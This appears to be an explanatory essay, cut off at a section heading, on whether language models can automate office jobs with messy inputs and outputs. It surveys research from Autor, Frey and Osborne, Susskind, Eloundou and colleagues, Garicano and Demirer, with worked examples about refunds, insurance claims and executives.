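# Can language models now automate jobs that messy inputs and outputs once protected from computers?

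## Why computers could not do jobs with messy inputs and outputs

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can read and write free-form language, which earlier software could do only for narrow tasks, and unreliably. Much office work consists of reading and writing this kind of language, for example to answer complaints, draft contracts or negotiate prices. The material people work from is messy, meaning that it has no fixed format and may be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. The results are often messy too, since a report or a deal has no single correct form and someone has to judge whether it is good.

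For decades, economists thought jobs with messy inputs and outputs were largely safe from computers, because computers follow rules and nobody could write down the rules for these jobs. Language models seem to remove that obstacle, but it is less clear how much protection the jobs lose as a result. The answer may differ between a clerk who answers letters and an executive who runs a company for years.

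### One angry email

A shop receives an email from a customer. The kettle came three weeks late, the lid is cracked, nobody answered the first complaint, it was meant to be a birthday present, and the shop had better put this right. The customer has attached a photograph and left out the order number. A clerk has to produce a refund decision and a reply, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. Work out who is writing, what went wrong and what the customer wants.
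2. Find the order.
3. Check it against the refund policy (say, a full refund for goods reported damaged within 30 days).
4. Settle what the policy leaves open, such as whether to add a voucher for the spoiled birthday.
5. Write a reply that deals with the complaint and does not make matters worse.
6. Send the money.

A programmer in 1995 could have automated finding the order, checking the policy and sending the money if someone typed in an order number, a date and a code for "damaged". Those steps are a lookup, a comparison and a transfer. Reading the email is harder to automate. A rule that searches for the word "refund" fails because this customer never uses it. A rule that searches for "cracked" finds the email about the kettle, but also one from a happy customer whose daughter "cracked up" at the gift card. Each fix to the rule brings new exceptions. So the clerk kept the job even after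 software had taken over half the steps, because a person still had to turn the email into data and the decision into a reply.

### Routine and nonroutine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave the standard explanation for this pattern. It split jobs into tasks and classed a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving a lorry may be dull, but it counted as nonroutine because nobody in 2003 could write the rules for steering one through city traffic. The paper classed record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's, as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, selling and managing other people as nonroutine.

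Their theory had two halves. Computers replace people in routine tasks, and they make people more productive in problem-solving and complex communication. A short formula holds both:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing power and N is nonroutine labour. R and C are added together, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other, and cheaper computing lowers the wage for routine work. N multiplies the bracket, so more computing raises the value of nonroutine work. In this model, a clerk who can calm customers gains from a faster order database. If β is one half, a fourfold rise in R + C doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine labour adds to output.

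American data fitted this explanation. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analytic and interactive work, and these shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same shifts were small and statistically insignificant. Autor and colleagues calculated that changes in tasks could explain about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

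They also limited their claim to the technology of the day, writing that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". To describe the state of the art in 1999, they quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston. Language programs could turn a simple sentence into a database query, but they handled idioms, metaphors, tangled syntax and bad grammar poorly, all of which are often found in angry emails. They noted that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Later writers sometimes repeated the conclusion without saying that it depended on the technology of the time.

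### Polanyi's paradox

A clerk who has read ten thousand complaints cannot say how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this difficulty in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." He observed that learning the theory of the motorcar, however thoroughly, cannot replace a driver's skill. Tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules, and Autor and colleagues based their definition of a nonroutine task on it.

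Autor (2014) named the resulting limit on automation in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A conventional programmer must understand every step of a task and write the steps down. People crack eggs, recognise a bird from a glimpse and write persuasive paragraphs without understanding the steps, so programmers can't write those steps down for a computer. Polanyi’s paradox also explains why computers could do arithmetic and formal logic before they could handle common sense and spoken language. People invented arithmetic and formal logic as explicit procedures that were easy to turn into software, but common sense and spoken language evolved without anyone needing to spell them out.

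Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. One, which he called environmental control, is for engineers to simplify a machine's surroundings until it can work by following rules. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, wheeled robots carried whole shelves across a level floor, and people picked and packed the items. Offices do this too. A shop can make customers fill in a web form, with a box for the order number and a menu of faults, which removes much of the mess before the software processes the request. This works less well for customers whose problem is not on the menu.

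Machine learning is the other route. Autor's example is recognising a chair. If a programmer defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools, but a looser definition will include tables. A learning program instead uses many labelled pictures to work out statistically which features make "chair" more likely, so nobody has to define a chair. In 2014 Autor found the results uneven and reported that computer scientists disagreed about how far such programs could improve. Some expected more data and computing power to bring them up to human level or beyond. Others suspected that they would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions, which would be a problem for businesses that employ people to notice them, as many do.

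### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

By then the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne had stopped dividing tasks into routine and nonroutine. Their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, argued that with enough data machines could already do almost any task, except those that ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | What made it hard in 2013 | Job descriptors used to measure it |
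|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Robots coped badly with clutter, irregular objects and dropped items | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Programs could generate novelty, but nobody could state clearly enough what makes it valuable | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Programs could not respond well to emotion or draw on unspoken common sense, even in plain text | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

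They used these bottlenecks to estimate the risk of automation for particular jobs. First, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about. They gave a job a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from the nine descriptors in the table, which come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Finally, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data, giving each a probability between 0 and 1. They called anything above 0.7 high risk, and jobs in that band made up 47 per cent of American employment.

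That percentage became famous and is easy to misread as a forecast of job losses, which *The Future of Employment* expressly does not make. It is an early example of what economists now call an exposure estimate. The accuracy check was narrow. When the researchers trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs, it scored 0.894 at sorting the other half, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that their judgements were consistent with the nine descriptors, but not that the judgements were right.

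Customer service representatives, who deal with the angry emails, scored 0.55, in the middle of the range. Chief executives scored 0.015, among the safest of all. But the researchers had labelled 70 occupations by hand and given chief executives a 0, so that low score largely reflects the researchers' own opinion. The opinion was reasonable in 2013, when chatbots could not hold a convincing typed conversation.

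### How a language model does without rules

Language models take Autor's second route, learning from examples, but the examples are text rather than pictures of chairs. In training, the program is given a passage and predicts the next word, and its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the right word more probable next time. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's reappraisal of their own forecasts, puts the quantity of text at more than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. The text includes complaints, apologies, contracts and many examples of people responding to one another. The program learns how such texts are put together, although no programmer has written a rule for what a complaint is. People then rate the program's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly.

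Applied to the kettle, the procedure is quite plain:

1. The shop's software passes the email to the model with an instruction to fill in certain fields.
2. The model returns structured data: product, kettle; fault, cracked lid; delivery, three weeks late; earlier complaint, yes; remedy wanted, unclear; order number, missing.
3. Ordinary software searches for the order by the sender's address, compares the dates with the policy and approves a refund.
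4. The model receives the decision and writes a reply that mentions the birthday.

Only the input and output steps have changed, and the old rule-based software still does the steps between them. Much of the economic interest in language models comes from their ability to connect free text to forty years of existing automation. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), who are testing models on tasks from across the American economy, treat text-based work in general as something a language model can address.

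A language model produces probable text, which can be false. This error is called hallucination. If the model invents an order number, the database lookup fails and the shop finds out at once, but if it falsely writes that a courier will collect the kettle on Tuesday, nobody may notice until then. Frey and Osborne noted that a program can catch invented references by searching for them, but that most outputs have no such clear benchmark of truth.

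### What the reappraisal changed

Of the three bottlenecks, social intelligence changed the most. Frey and Osborne's new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too. They expected many jobs without face-to-face contact, including call centre work, to disappear. They still thought that work built on long relationships was safe. They noted that Amazon gave leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager but used AI to negotiate smaller contracts, and they doubted that a firm would entrust its oldest customers to a program that regularly makes things up. Much of a chief executive's work depends on such relationships, whereas refunding a kettle is mostly a transaction.

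They conceded less on creativity. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Training needs a target, which is hard to specify when the aim is something entirely new. Their example was Marcel Duchamp, who submitted a urinal as a work of art in 1917, an idea that no study of impressionist paintings would have produced. They thought physical work in unpredictable places was nearly as safe from automation as before, partly because a hallucination in traffic can kill someone. They also thought it was a mistake to call generative AI, in its form at the time, an automation technology, since a person still had to write the prompt, choose among the results and usually edit them.

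Some of this is now out of date. Frey and Osborne suspected that the models of 2023 were already near the limit of what the method could achieve, because developers were running short of fresh text and training was so expensive. Three years later, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) re-examined the same bottlenecks in *Rethinking Automation Risk* and concluded that advances in AI had narrowed or eliminated many of them. They cite robots that recover a dropped object, systems that pick up emotional cues about as well as people do, and Spotify's announcement that most of its developers now review code written by AI and no longer need to write their own. Their evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. In one experiment they cite, people rated jokes from an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. That makes it likely that a model can write a reply to a customer,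 but a joke takes only seconds to read and judge, so it remains unclear whether a model can keep a supplier on good terms through a bad year.

### Susskind's objection

Before language models became well known, the economist Daniel Susskind had challenged the reasoning behind the old boundary. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) listed tasks that economists had said machines could not do but that machines were soon doing, among them reading handwriting and identifying birds. The usual explanation was that learning programs had uncovered the tacit rules that people follow. Susskind thought this was at best half the explanation, because many machines follow rules that no person has ever followed, even tacitly. Two such machines did not depend on an expert's ability to explain anything. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by evaluating some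 200 million moves a second, and a program that matched dermatologists at spotting skin cancer compared each new picture with 129,450 past cases.

If that is right, human tacit knowledge limited only the machines that programmers built by copying a person's method. Autor and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote, which noted that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. Susskind proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning whether anyone can devise a routine that lets a machine do it, whatever form the routine takes.

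The objection succeeds in the sense that people's inability to explain how they do a task no longer shows that a machine cannot do it. Susskind's replacement test is less useful for prediction. Often the only way to learn that a task is routinisable is to watch a machine do it, so the test gives no list of safe jobs in advance. Relying on the machine also carries a risk, because a program that reaches human results by a non-human route may fail where no human would. Frey and Osborne describe an amateur Go player who, with a computer's help, found tactics that a top Go program had not met in training, and beat it convincingly.

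Polanyi's paradox is still used to argue that computers cannot replace some workers. In August 2026, MIT SHASS's *Why AI can’t replicate the experienced executive’s gut instinct* highlighted a Forbes article that applies the paradox to executives. The article's claim is that their intuition rests on unwritten knowledge and years of subconscious pattern recognition. Susskind has a good reply to the point about pattern recognition, which is that learning programs recognise patterns too. The point about unwritten knowledge is harder to dismiss. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* makes it better, arguing that a model built from documented data cannot capture what nobody documented. An executive may know that a certain supplier always stalls in December, or that two department heads have not spoken since the merger. A model without this knowledge lacks facts rather than rules,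 and a firm can supply some of those facts by writing them down or by opening its files to the model.

### Four things that "messy" can mean

The word "messy" has been covering several difficulties at once, and a machine may overcome one of them and be stuck on the next.

Often "messy" means only that the material has no set format, as with the kettle email, a scanned invoice, a recorded phone call or a folder of meeting notes. Language models plainly help with such material, unlike rule-based software.

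A job can also be messy because its goal is unclear. The customer wants the shop to "put this right", but the shop has probably never decided how much to offer in vouchers to keep a customer's goodwill. The clerk still has only a small range of sensible answers to choose from, whereas an executive told to make the company stronger has to decide what that means before acting. Frey and Osborne raise the same problem about art, where it is unclear what to optimise for.

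The email also leaves out context, such as the four kettles the customer has sent back this year, or the whole batch that left the factory with bad lids. The clerk may have heard about the batch over lunch. Unless someone gives the model this information or a way to look it up, its reply may be fluent but based on the wrong decision.

The output may also be hard to check. A supervisor can read a refund reply in half a minute, but an expert needs hours to assess a market analysis. It may take years to learn whether a decision to enter a new country was right, and by then so much else has happened that nobody can be sure what caused the result. This is also a problem for learning programs, which need feedback to improve and get little of it from such work.

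Economists focused on computers' inability to read and write free text, which language models have largely overcome. But these jobs have also always involved unclear goals, missing context and results that can't be verified. These problems are mild in the clerk's job and severe in the executive's, and only evidence from actual work can show how well models handle them.

### Three senses of "feasible"

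Even a clear result on those points leaves room for confusion, because people who call a job automatable may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the output is good enough. Strict automation requires that the shop can send the model's reply without a person editing it. If a clerk still corrects each draft, the model is assisting the clerk, though the shop may need fewer clerks.

People who say a job can be automated may mean that automating it saves money. Suppose a clerk earning $20 an hour spends six minutes on an email, which costs $2. A model drafts the reply for five cents, but the clerk needs four minutes to check it, so the shop saves about 60 cents. Sending the drafts unchecked would save $1.95 each, but if one in fifty contains a mistake that costs the shop $100, the average loss of $2 an email cancels the saving. These figures are invented, but in general, checking and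 errors can cost many times more than the model. Wages also affect whether automation saves money. *The Future of Employment* notes that cotton production in the eighteenth century mechanised first in Britain, where labour was expensive relative to machinery.

They may also mean that automation is permitted. A law, a regulator, a contract or the firm's own policy can require a human decision, however good the machine's decisions are. When Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013, California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars on the road. Frey and Osborne declined to predict how long such changes would take or whether the public would accept them. They also left out wages and the price of machinery, so their 47 per cent estimate covers only technical capability.

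## From tasks a model can do to jobs it can take over

Frey and Osborne estimated the risk to whole occupations. Later researchers mostly rate single tasks and then add up the ratings for each job. Both steps can go wrong, but most of the disagreement is about the second, because a model might be able to do nearly every task listed for a job and still be unable to take over the job.

### What exposure estimates measure

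The best-known task ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They used O\*NET, the American database that Frey and Osborne also used, which lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. They assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality.

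Raters chose from three labels. A task was "directly exposed" if a model alone in a chat window could halve the time it took. It was "exposed through software" if that saving would need extra software around the model, for example to fetch records or handle images. Otherwise it was "not exposed". People rated the database's work activities and some of its tasks, and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, separately rated all the tasks.

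Suppose a job has ten equal tasks, of which three are directly exposed, five are exposed through software and two are not exposed. The job's score depends on how much the software counts, and so does the share of the workforce that passes the halfway mark:

| What counts as exposed | Score of the ten-task job | US workers in jobs scoring at least half (human ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 30% | about 3% |
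| The model, plus software at half weight | 55% | about 19% |
| The model, plus software at full weight | 80% | up to 49% |

The rise from 3 to 19 per cent therefore comes entirely from software that developers could build around the model. Eloundou and colleagues chose the half weight to allow for the investment such software needs, which they did not measure. They remarked that GPT-4 does not know what time it is but can easily be given a watch. Developers have since given models many tools, so the 3 per cent figure, which describes a bare model of 2023, is a poor guide to present systems.

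Computers used to threaten mainly routine work in the middle of the pay scale, but in these ratings exposure rose with wages. On the half-weight measure, no workers in the occupations that need the least preparation were more than half exposed, compared with about 35 per cent in the second-highest of five preparation levels and 26 per cent in the highest. Exposure was high in jobs that rely on writing and programming and low in jobs that rely on science and critical thinking.

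### Why exposure is not automation

If a model halves the time a letter takes, someone still spends the other half on it. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to cover both helping a worker and replacing one, and they forecast neither. Their checks suggested that when a model could halve the time a task takes, it could usually do the core of the task or nearly all of it. But a firm that wants to remove the worker still has to handle the rest, which often includes checking the model's work.

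The ratings are also rough. The human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, and they mostly didn't know whose job an activity belonged to when they rated it. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81 per cent of labels for direct exposure, but agreement was easy because most of the answers were "no", and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Raters had particular trouble with some of the messiest parts of office work: meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement.

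A more basic problem is that an exposure score treats a job as a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks depend on earlier ones, and that a list may leave out things competent workers do but nobody writes down. They wrote that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs do not break down into tasks. Two groups of economists have since tried to model how the tasks in a job depend on one another, and they reach different conclusions.

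### When a job splits

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong note that firms pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, rather than for individual tasks. They argue that AI's effect depends on both which tasks it can do and what it costs to break the bundle. They borrow the idea from Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist because coordinating everything through markets is expensive. Coordination also limits how finely people can divide up work. The journalist Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, recounts Garicano's example of a historian who studies only 13 May 1775 and would constantly have to consult the specialists in 12 May and 14 May.

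In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help with one while a person still does both, or it can take over that task and leave the person with the other. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows the choice a firm faces.

An insurance claims handler costs a firm $1 a minute. Each claim takes 30 minutes to assess from the documents and 30 minutes to settle with the claimant, which comes to $60. If AI helps with the assessment and cuts it to 15 minutes, the claim costs $45. If AI does the assessment alone for $1 and the handler only settles, the claim costs $31 plus the cost of separating the two tasks. Splitting is therefore cheaper as long as separation costs less than $14. In general, the job splits when

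m + s < a

where m is the cost of the task when AI does it alone, s is the cost of separation and a is the cost of the task when a person does it with AI's help.

If the handler can understand the AI's assessment in five minutes, the claim costs $36 and the firm splits the job. If the handler needs 20 minutes with the documents before talking sensibly to the claimant, splitting the job brings the cost to $51, and the firm does better to keep one person on the whole claim. Garicano and colleagues call the first kind of bundle weak and the second strong.

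Better AI can weaken the case for splitting a job. If the assisted assessment took five minutes instead of 15, splitting would be worthwhile only if separation cost less than $4. But a better model may also write a better briefing for the handler, which lowers s.

Even when a strong bundle keeps a person in the job, AI can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 claims a week and each handler works 40 hours. It needs 25 handlers without AI, about 19 if AI assists them and about 15 if the job splits with a five-minute handover. The number of claims depends on accidents, so cheaper handling brings in few more. In Garicano and colleagues' analysis of weak bundles, AI replaces labour when demand responds little enough to price. The arithmetic suggests that AI assistance in a strong bundle can cut jobs for the same reason, though by less.

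*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, takes as its starting point a hopeful view from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. A lawyer could then spend less time on routine documents and more on the client's aims. But if each case takes a tenth of the time, a firm needs ten times as many cases, or much more work on each, to keep all its lawyers busy.

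### What holds tasks together

*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, argues that the main reason for keeping tasks together is that nobody can tell in advance which ones a customer will need. A call about a small bug may uncover a serious problem with the account. If AI takes the easy part and a person the delicate part, the call has to pass back and forth between them. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised model for two years. The firm still relied on people to notice what customers were not saying outright and to prevent the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager there said that if those tasks were split off, "the coordination cost would be too high".

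Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record will interpret the scan better than one who sees only the image. An account of the bundle paper on longform.social adds that tasks can share context, meaning they draw on the same background knowledge, which someone would have to pass on if the tasks were split.

Responsibility is another reason. When a person signs work that AI drafted, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a mistake. Clients, banks and regulators want one person to answer for all of the work.

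These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. We cannot work out from one manager's opinion what the handovers at the Hangzhou firm would cost, and a better model would change that cost. Garicano also points to accountants, whom Frey and Osborne gave a 94 per cent chance of automation. A decade later the US had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5 per cent through 2034 while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6 per cent. Garicano's explanation is that clerks record transactions, which is easy to separate from other work, whereas accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign the audit. However, for most of that decade computers could not read a client's file and give an opinion on it, so the continued employment of accountants is weak evidence about language models.

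Radiology is a favourite example on this side of the argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2025 radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the United States, with an average income of $520,000. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives three explanations: models do worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept machines working alone, and radiologists spend most of their time on things other than diagnosis. Only the third is about the job being a bundle of tasks. If the first two obstacles went away, the job would depend on that bundle alone for protection.

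The case of iKang, a Chinese company that provides health check-ups, suggests that whether AI can take over a job depends on the employer. The University of Hong Kong centre where Li and Wu work has studied the company. According to CAMO (2026), AI there reads images first and senior radiologists review them. The AI performed about as well as the most senior radiologists, labour costs fell, and the radiologists who stayed tended to be more experienced and on higher basic pay. A radiologist's tasks are probably less tightly bundled at a company that reads large numbers of check-up images than at a hospital, where the radiologist also advises surgeons and trains junior doctors.

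### The messy jobs thesis

Garicano, Li and Wu turned the argument into a book, *Messy Jobs*, which came out in June 2026. In it, "messy" means more than unformatted documents. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* places all knowledge work on a spectrum from clean to messy. The clean end is a single defined task, such as filling in a tax form from payslips and receipts that arrive by email, and the messy end is work like running a factory, which involves many tasks that affect one another and that nobody can fully specify beforehand. By this definition the tax preparer's job is clean even though its inputs are unformatted, so Garicano, Li and Wu largely concede that AI can now deal with unformatted documents.

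The thesis depends on what Garicano calls the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can finish the work without supervision. Below the threshold, AI makes the worker more productive, as cruise control helps a driver, while above it, AI replaces the worker. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk at Princeton, the threshold rises as work becomes messier. A government can also raise it by requiring a human signature, as some European countries do with notaries.

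A threshold also means that rising pay in an exposed job does not show that the job is safe. Garicano expects workers with simple tasks to become steadily more productive and better paid as AI improves, until AI can do the work without them and the price of their work collapses. A customer support agent, for example, may benefit from AI's suggestions for years and then lose the job to the same system.

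In the Princeton talk, Garicano expected only a few per cent of jobs to be clean and checkable. Most careers would fall in the middle, combining thinking with social and physical work, and another group would depend on authority and relationships. His forecast is far milder than Amodei's, in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The two forecasts differ largely over how many jobs are clean, and neither is based on a measurement of that number.

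In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, the journalist Bethany McLean and the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales pressed Garicano on where the framework holds and where it fails. Coy reports that Garicano sees one limit to it, which is that messiness protects a job only when the work also requires hard thinking. A receptionist's job is messy because every visitor wants something different, but a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because the work requires little difficult thinking. This is a large exception, because much clerical work is varied but not very difficult.

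Another weakness is that there is no good measure of a bundle's strength before AI is applied to the job. Garicano said in the talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Without such a measure, people may call a bundle strong just because the job has survived so far.

A strong bundle of tasks may also protect one worker at another's expense. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a firm that chooses how to divide tasks among jobs. In the model, automation splits a job when anyone can run the machine through a standard interface, but the job can grow when running the machine takes knowledge the worker already has. The task that AI now does under an expert's supervision may have belonged to someone less expert, whose job then disappears. For example, a senior lawyer who uses a model for drafting may do more than before and no longer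 need a junior.

### How chaining removes the handovers

In the bundle model, the cost of separating tasks comes from passing work between AI and a person. If AI does several steps in a row, it doesn't need to hand work to a person between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea and treats production as a sequence of steps that must all be completed.

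A person can do a step by hand, or instruct an AI and check its output. AI can also do a run of consecutive steps, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, with a person checking only the last output. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time for a chain is

c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the final step once, and each q is the probability that the AI gets one step right. A longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere, but it needs no more checking per attempt.

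As a result, AI may do steps that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI only the last, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, which takes 4 units per attempt, AI needs about four attempts on average, but the total is only 15.6 units. AI does the middle step, even though it usually fails at it, because a person doing that step would interrupt the chain.

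Chaining can also make change sudden. Suppose a simple claim has five steps: read the claim, find the policy, compare the two, calculate the payment and draft the letter. Each step takes a handler 4 minutes, so the whole claim takes 20. Instructing the AI and checking the final letter takes 6 minutes, and the AI is equally reliable at every step.

| Success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Handler's time per claim |
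|---|---|---|
| 70% | Handler does all five steps | 20 minutes |
| 78% | Handler does all five steps | 20 minutes |
| 80% | AI does all five steps | 18.3 minutes |
| 90% | AI does all five steps | 10.2 minutes |
| 95% | AI does all five steps | 7.8 minutes |

Raising the AI's reliability from 70 to 78 per cent doesn't change how the firm works, but at 80 per cent the firm moves all five steps to AI at once. The switch saves little time at first, but every later gain in reliability saves more. Someone who looked only at the first two rows might conclude that AI was no use for claims.

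The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples in one block, which is easy to hand over to AI. A tutor needs the same materials in the middle of a conversation with a student.

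Data on how people use AI provide some evidence for this pattern. Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou's exposure ratings with Anthropic's data on what people do with its models. They took the order of steps from descriptions of business processes by people who carry them out, and had a language model order the tasks for jobs outside those processes. The steps that AI carries out come in consecutive runs more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the ones whose neighbours it also does. AI also does less of the work where exposed steps are scattered. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the data miss, but comparing similar steps across workflows makes that less likely to explain the whole pattern.

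The model's weak point is its assumption that a person can recognise a bad result at the end, and can do so as quickly after ten steps as after one. Demirer and colleagues note that their argument still holds if checking time grows with the length of the chain, provided each step adds less checking time than the step itself would take. But a letter can read well and rest on the wrong policy document, and the reviewer may have to redo the comparison to find out. The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the time needed to check it and try again.

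The two theories are compatible, even though they reach different conclusions. Demirer and colleagues include a cost for passing work from one person to another, which they say plays the same role as the cost of unbundling in Garicano's model. In one of their examples, three workers with separate jobs produce a unit for 9 when handovers are free. Giving the first two jobs to one person raises the cost to 16, because that person needs more skills and higher pay. When handovers take time, the three separate jobs cost 18.5 and the combined version costs 18. So handover costs can hold a job together, as Garicano says. But with chaining, AI can take over the steps on both sides of a handover, and the handover cost then no longer protects the workers' jobs.

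### Which tasks go first

Pay depends on which tasks AI removes from a job. David Autor, whose work on routine tasks shaped the older theory, and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. According to an article in The Atlantic, quoted in Futurist Gerd's *The Future of Work & Jobs, impacted by AI*, computers took over many of the accounting clerks' least expert tasks, such as recording transactions and calculating by hand, which left the clerks more time for complex work. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining job, so pay rose while the number of clerks fell.

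The reverse happened to inventory clerks. Technology took over the more expert part of the job and left work that more people could do, so employment grew and pay fell. Computers automated part of the job in both occupations, and counting the automated tasks would not have predicted the difference.

Travel agents' jobs changed in much the same way as accounting clerks'. Silicon Continent reports that employment of travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, because customers could easily book flights without them. The agents who stayed plan complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. An occupation can therefore lose its easier tasks and leave better jobs for far fewer people.

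### A claims handler and a chief executive

Much of a claims handler's work would score as exposed, since it consists of reading documents, applying a policy and writing letters. Under the bundle model, however, whether AI can take over the work depends on the claim. A cracked windscreen needs a photograph, a policy check and a payment, and a person can take over at any point without much background. In a disputed injury claim, what the claimant says on the phone affects how the handler reads the medical report, so the two tasks are harder to split between AI and a person. Insurers have difficulty telling these claims apart at the start, because a minor collision can turn into an injury claim two weeks later. The bundle model predicts that if insurers can sort claims reliably, AI will take the simple ones and people will handle fewer but harder ones.

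Under the chaining model, simple claims have even less protection, because their steps run in sequence and a person can check the payment and letter at the end. The model also predicts that little will change until AI is reliable enough, and that much will change soon afterwards. A phone call or a visit to the damaged car in the middle would interrupt the chain. The model assumes the order of steps is fixed, but an insurer could move the call to the beginning and automate everything after it.

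Under Autor and Thompson's distinction, the pay of the remaining handlers depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over data entry and standard letters, those who stay will need more expertise and should earn more. If it takes over judging what a claim is worth and leaves them to calm the claimant, more people could do the job and it should pay less.

A chief executive also has many exposed tasks, such as reading reports, comparing options and drafting speeches. AI could do these in chains, with the executive checking only the final briefing, but conversations with directors, customers and staff come between the tasks and would keep the chains short. The final check also helps little when a decision takes years to prove right or wrong, and a firm can't keep repeating such a decision until it succeeds. So the chaining model predicts that AI will take over much of the preparation but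 few of the decisions.

Garicano reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Contracts and procedures never cover everything, so a firm needs someone with the authority to settle the rest, such as which department goes without when all of them want money. That person must learn things that staff tell only someone they trust, must risk losing the job over a bad decision, and must have enough standing that those who lose out accept it. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire such authority, but thinks this would require legal institutions that do not yet exist.

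This argument is a stronger reason to keep a person in the post than to have that person do the work. An executive could sign whatever the model recommends and still be the one the board dismisses. A company without staff also doesn't need anyone to settle conflicts among them. Garicano's newsletter describes Base44, an app-building company that Maor Shlomo founded with about $15,000 and no employees. He used Anthropic's Claude to write 90 per cent of the user-facing code. Within six months the company had more than 250,000 users, and the software company Wix bought it for $80 million. Shlomo still made the decisions but had no conflicts between departments to settle.

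## Expert ratings of single pieces of text work

Eloundou and colleagues judged from short descriptions whether a language model would help with a task. Researchers have since given models the tasks and had people who do such work for a living grade the results. The largest such study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 language models, covering more than 6,000 of the tasks in O\*NET.

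### How the MIT study worked

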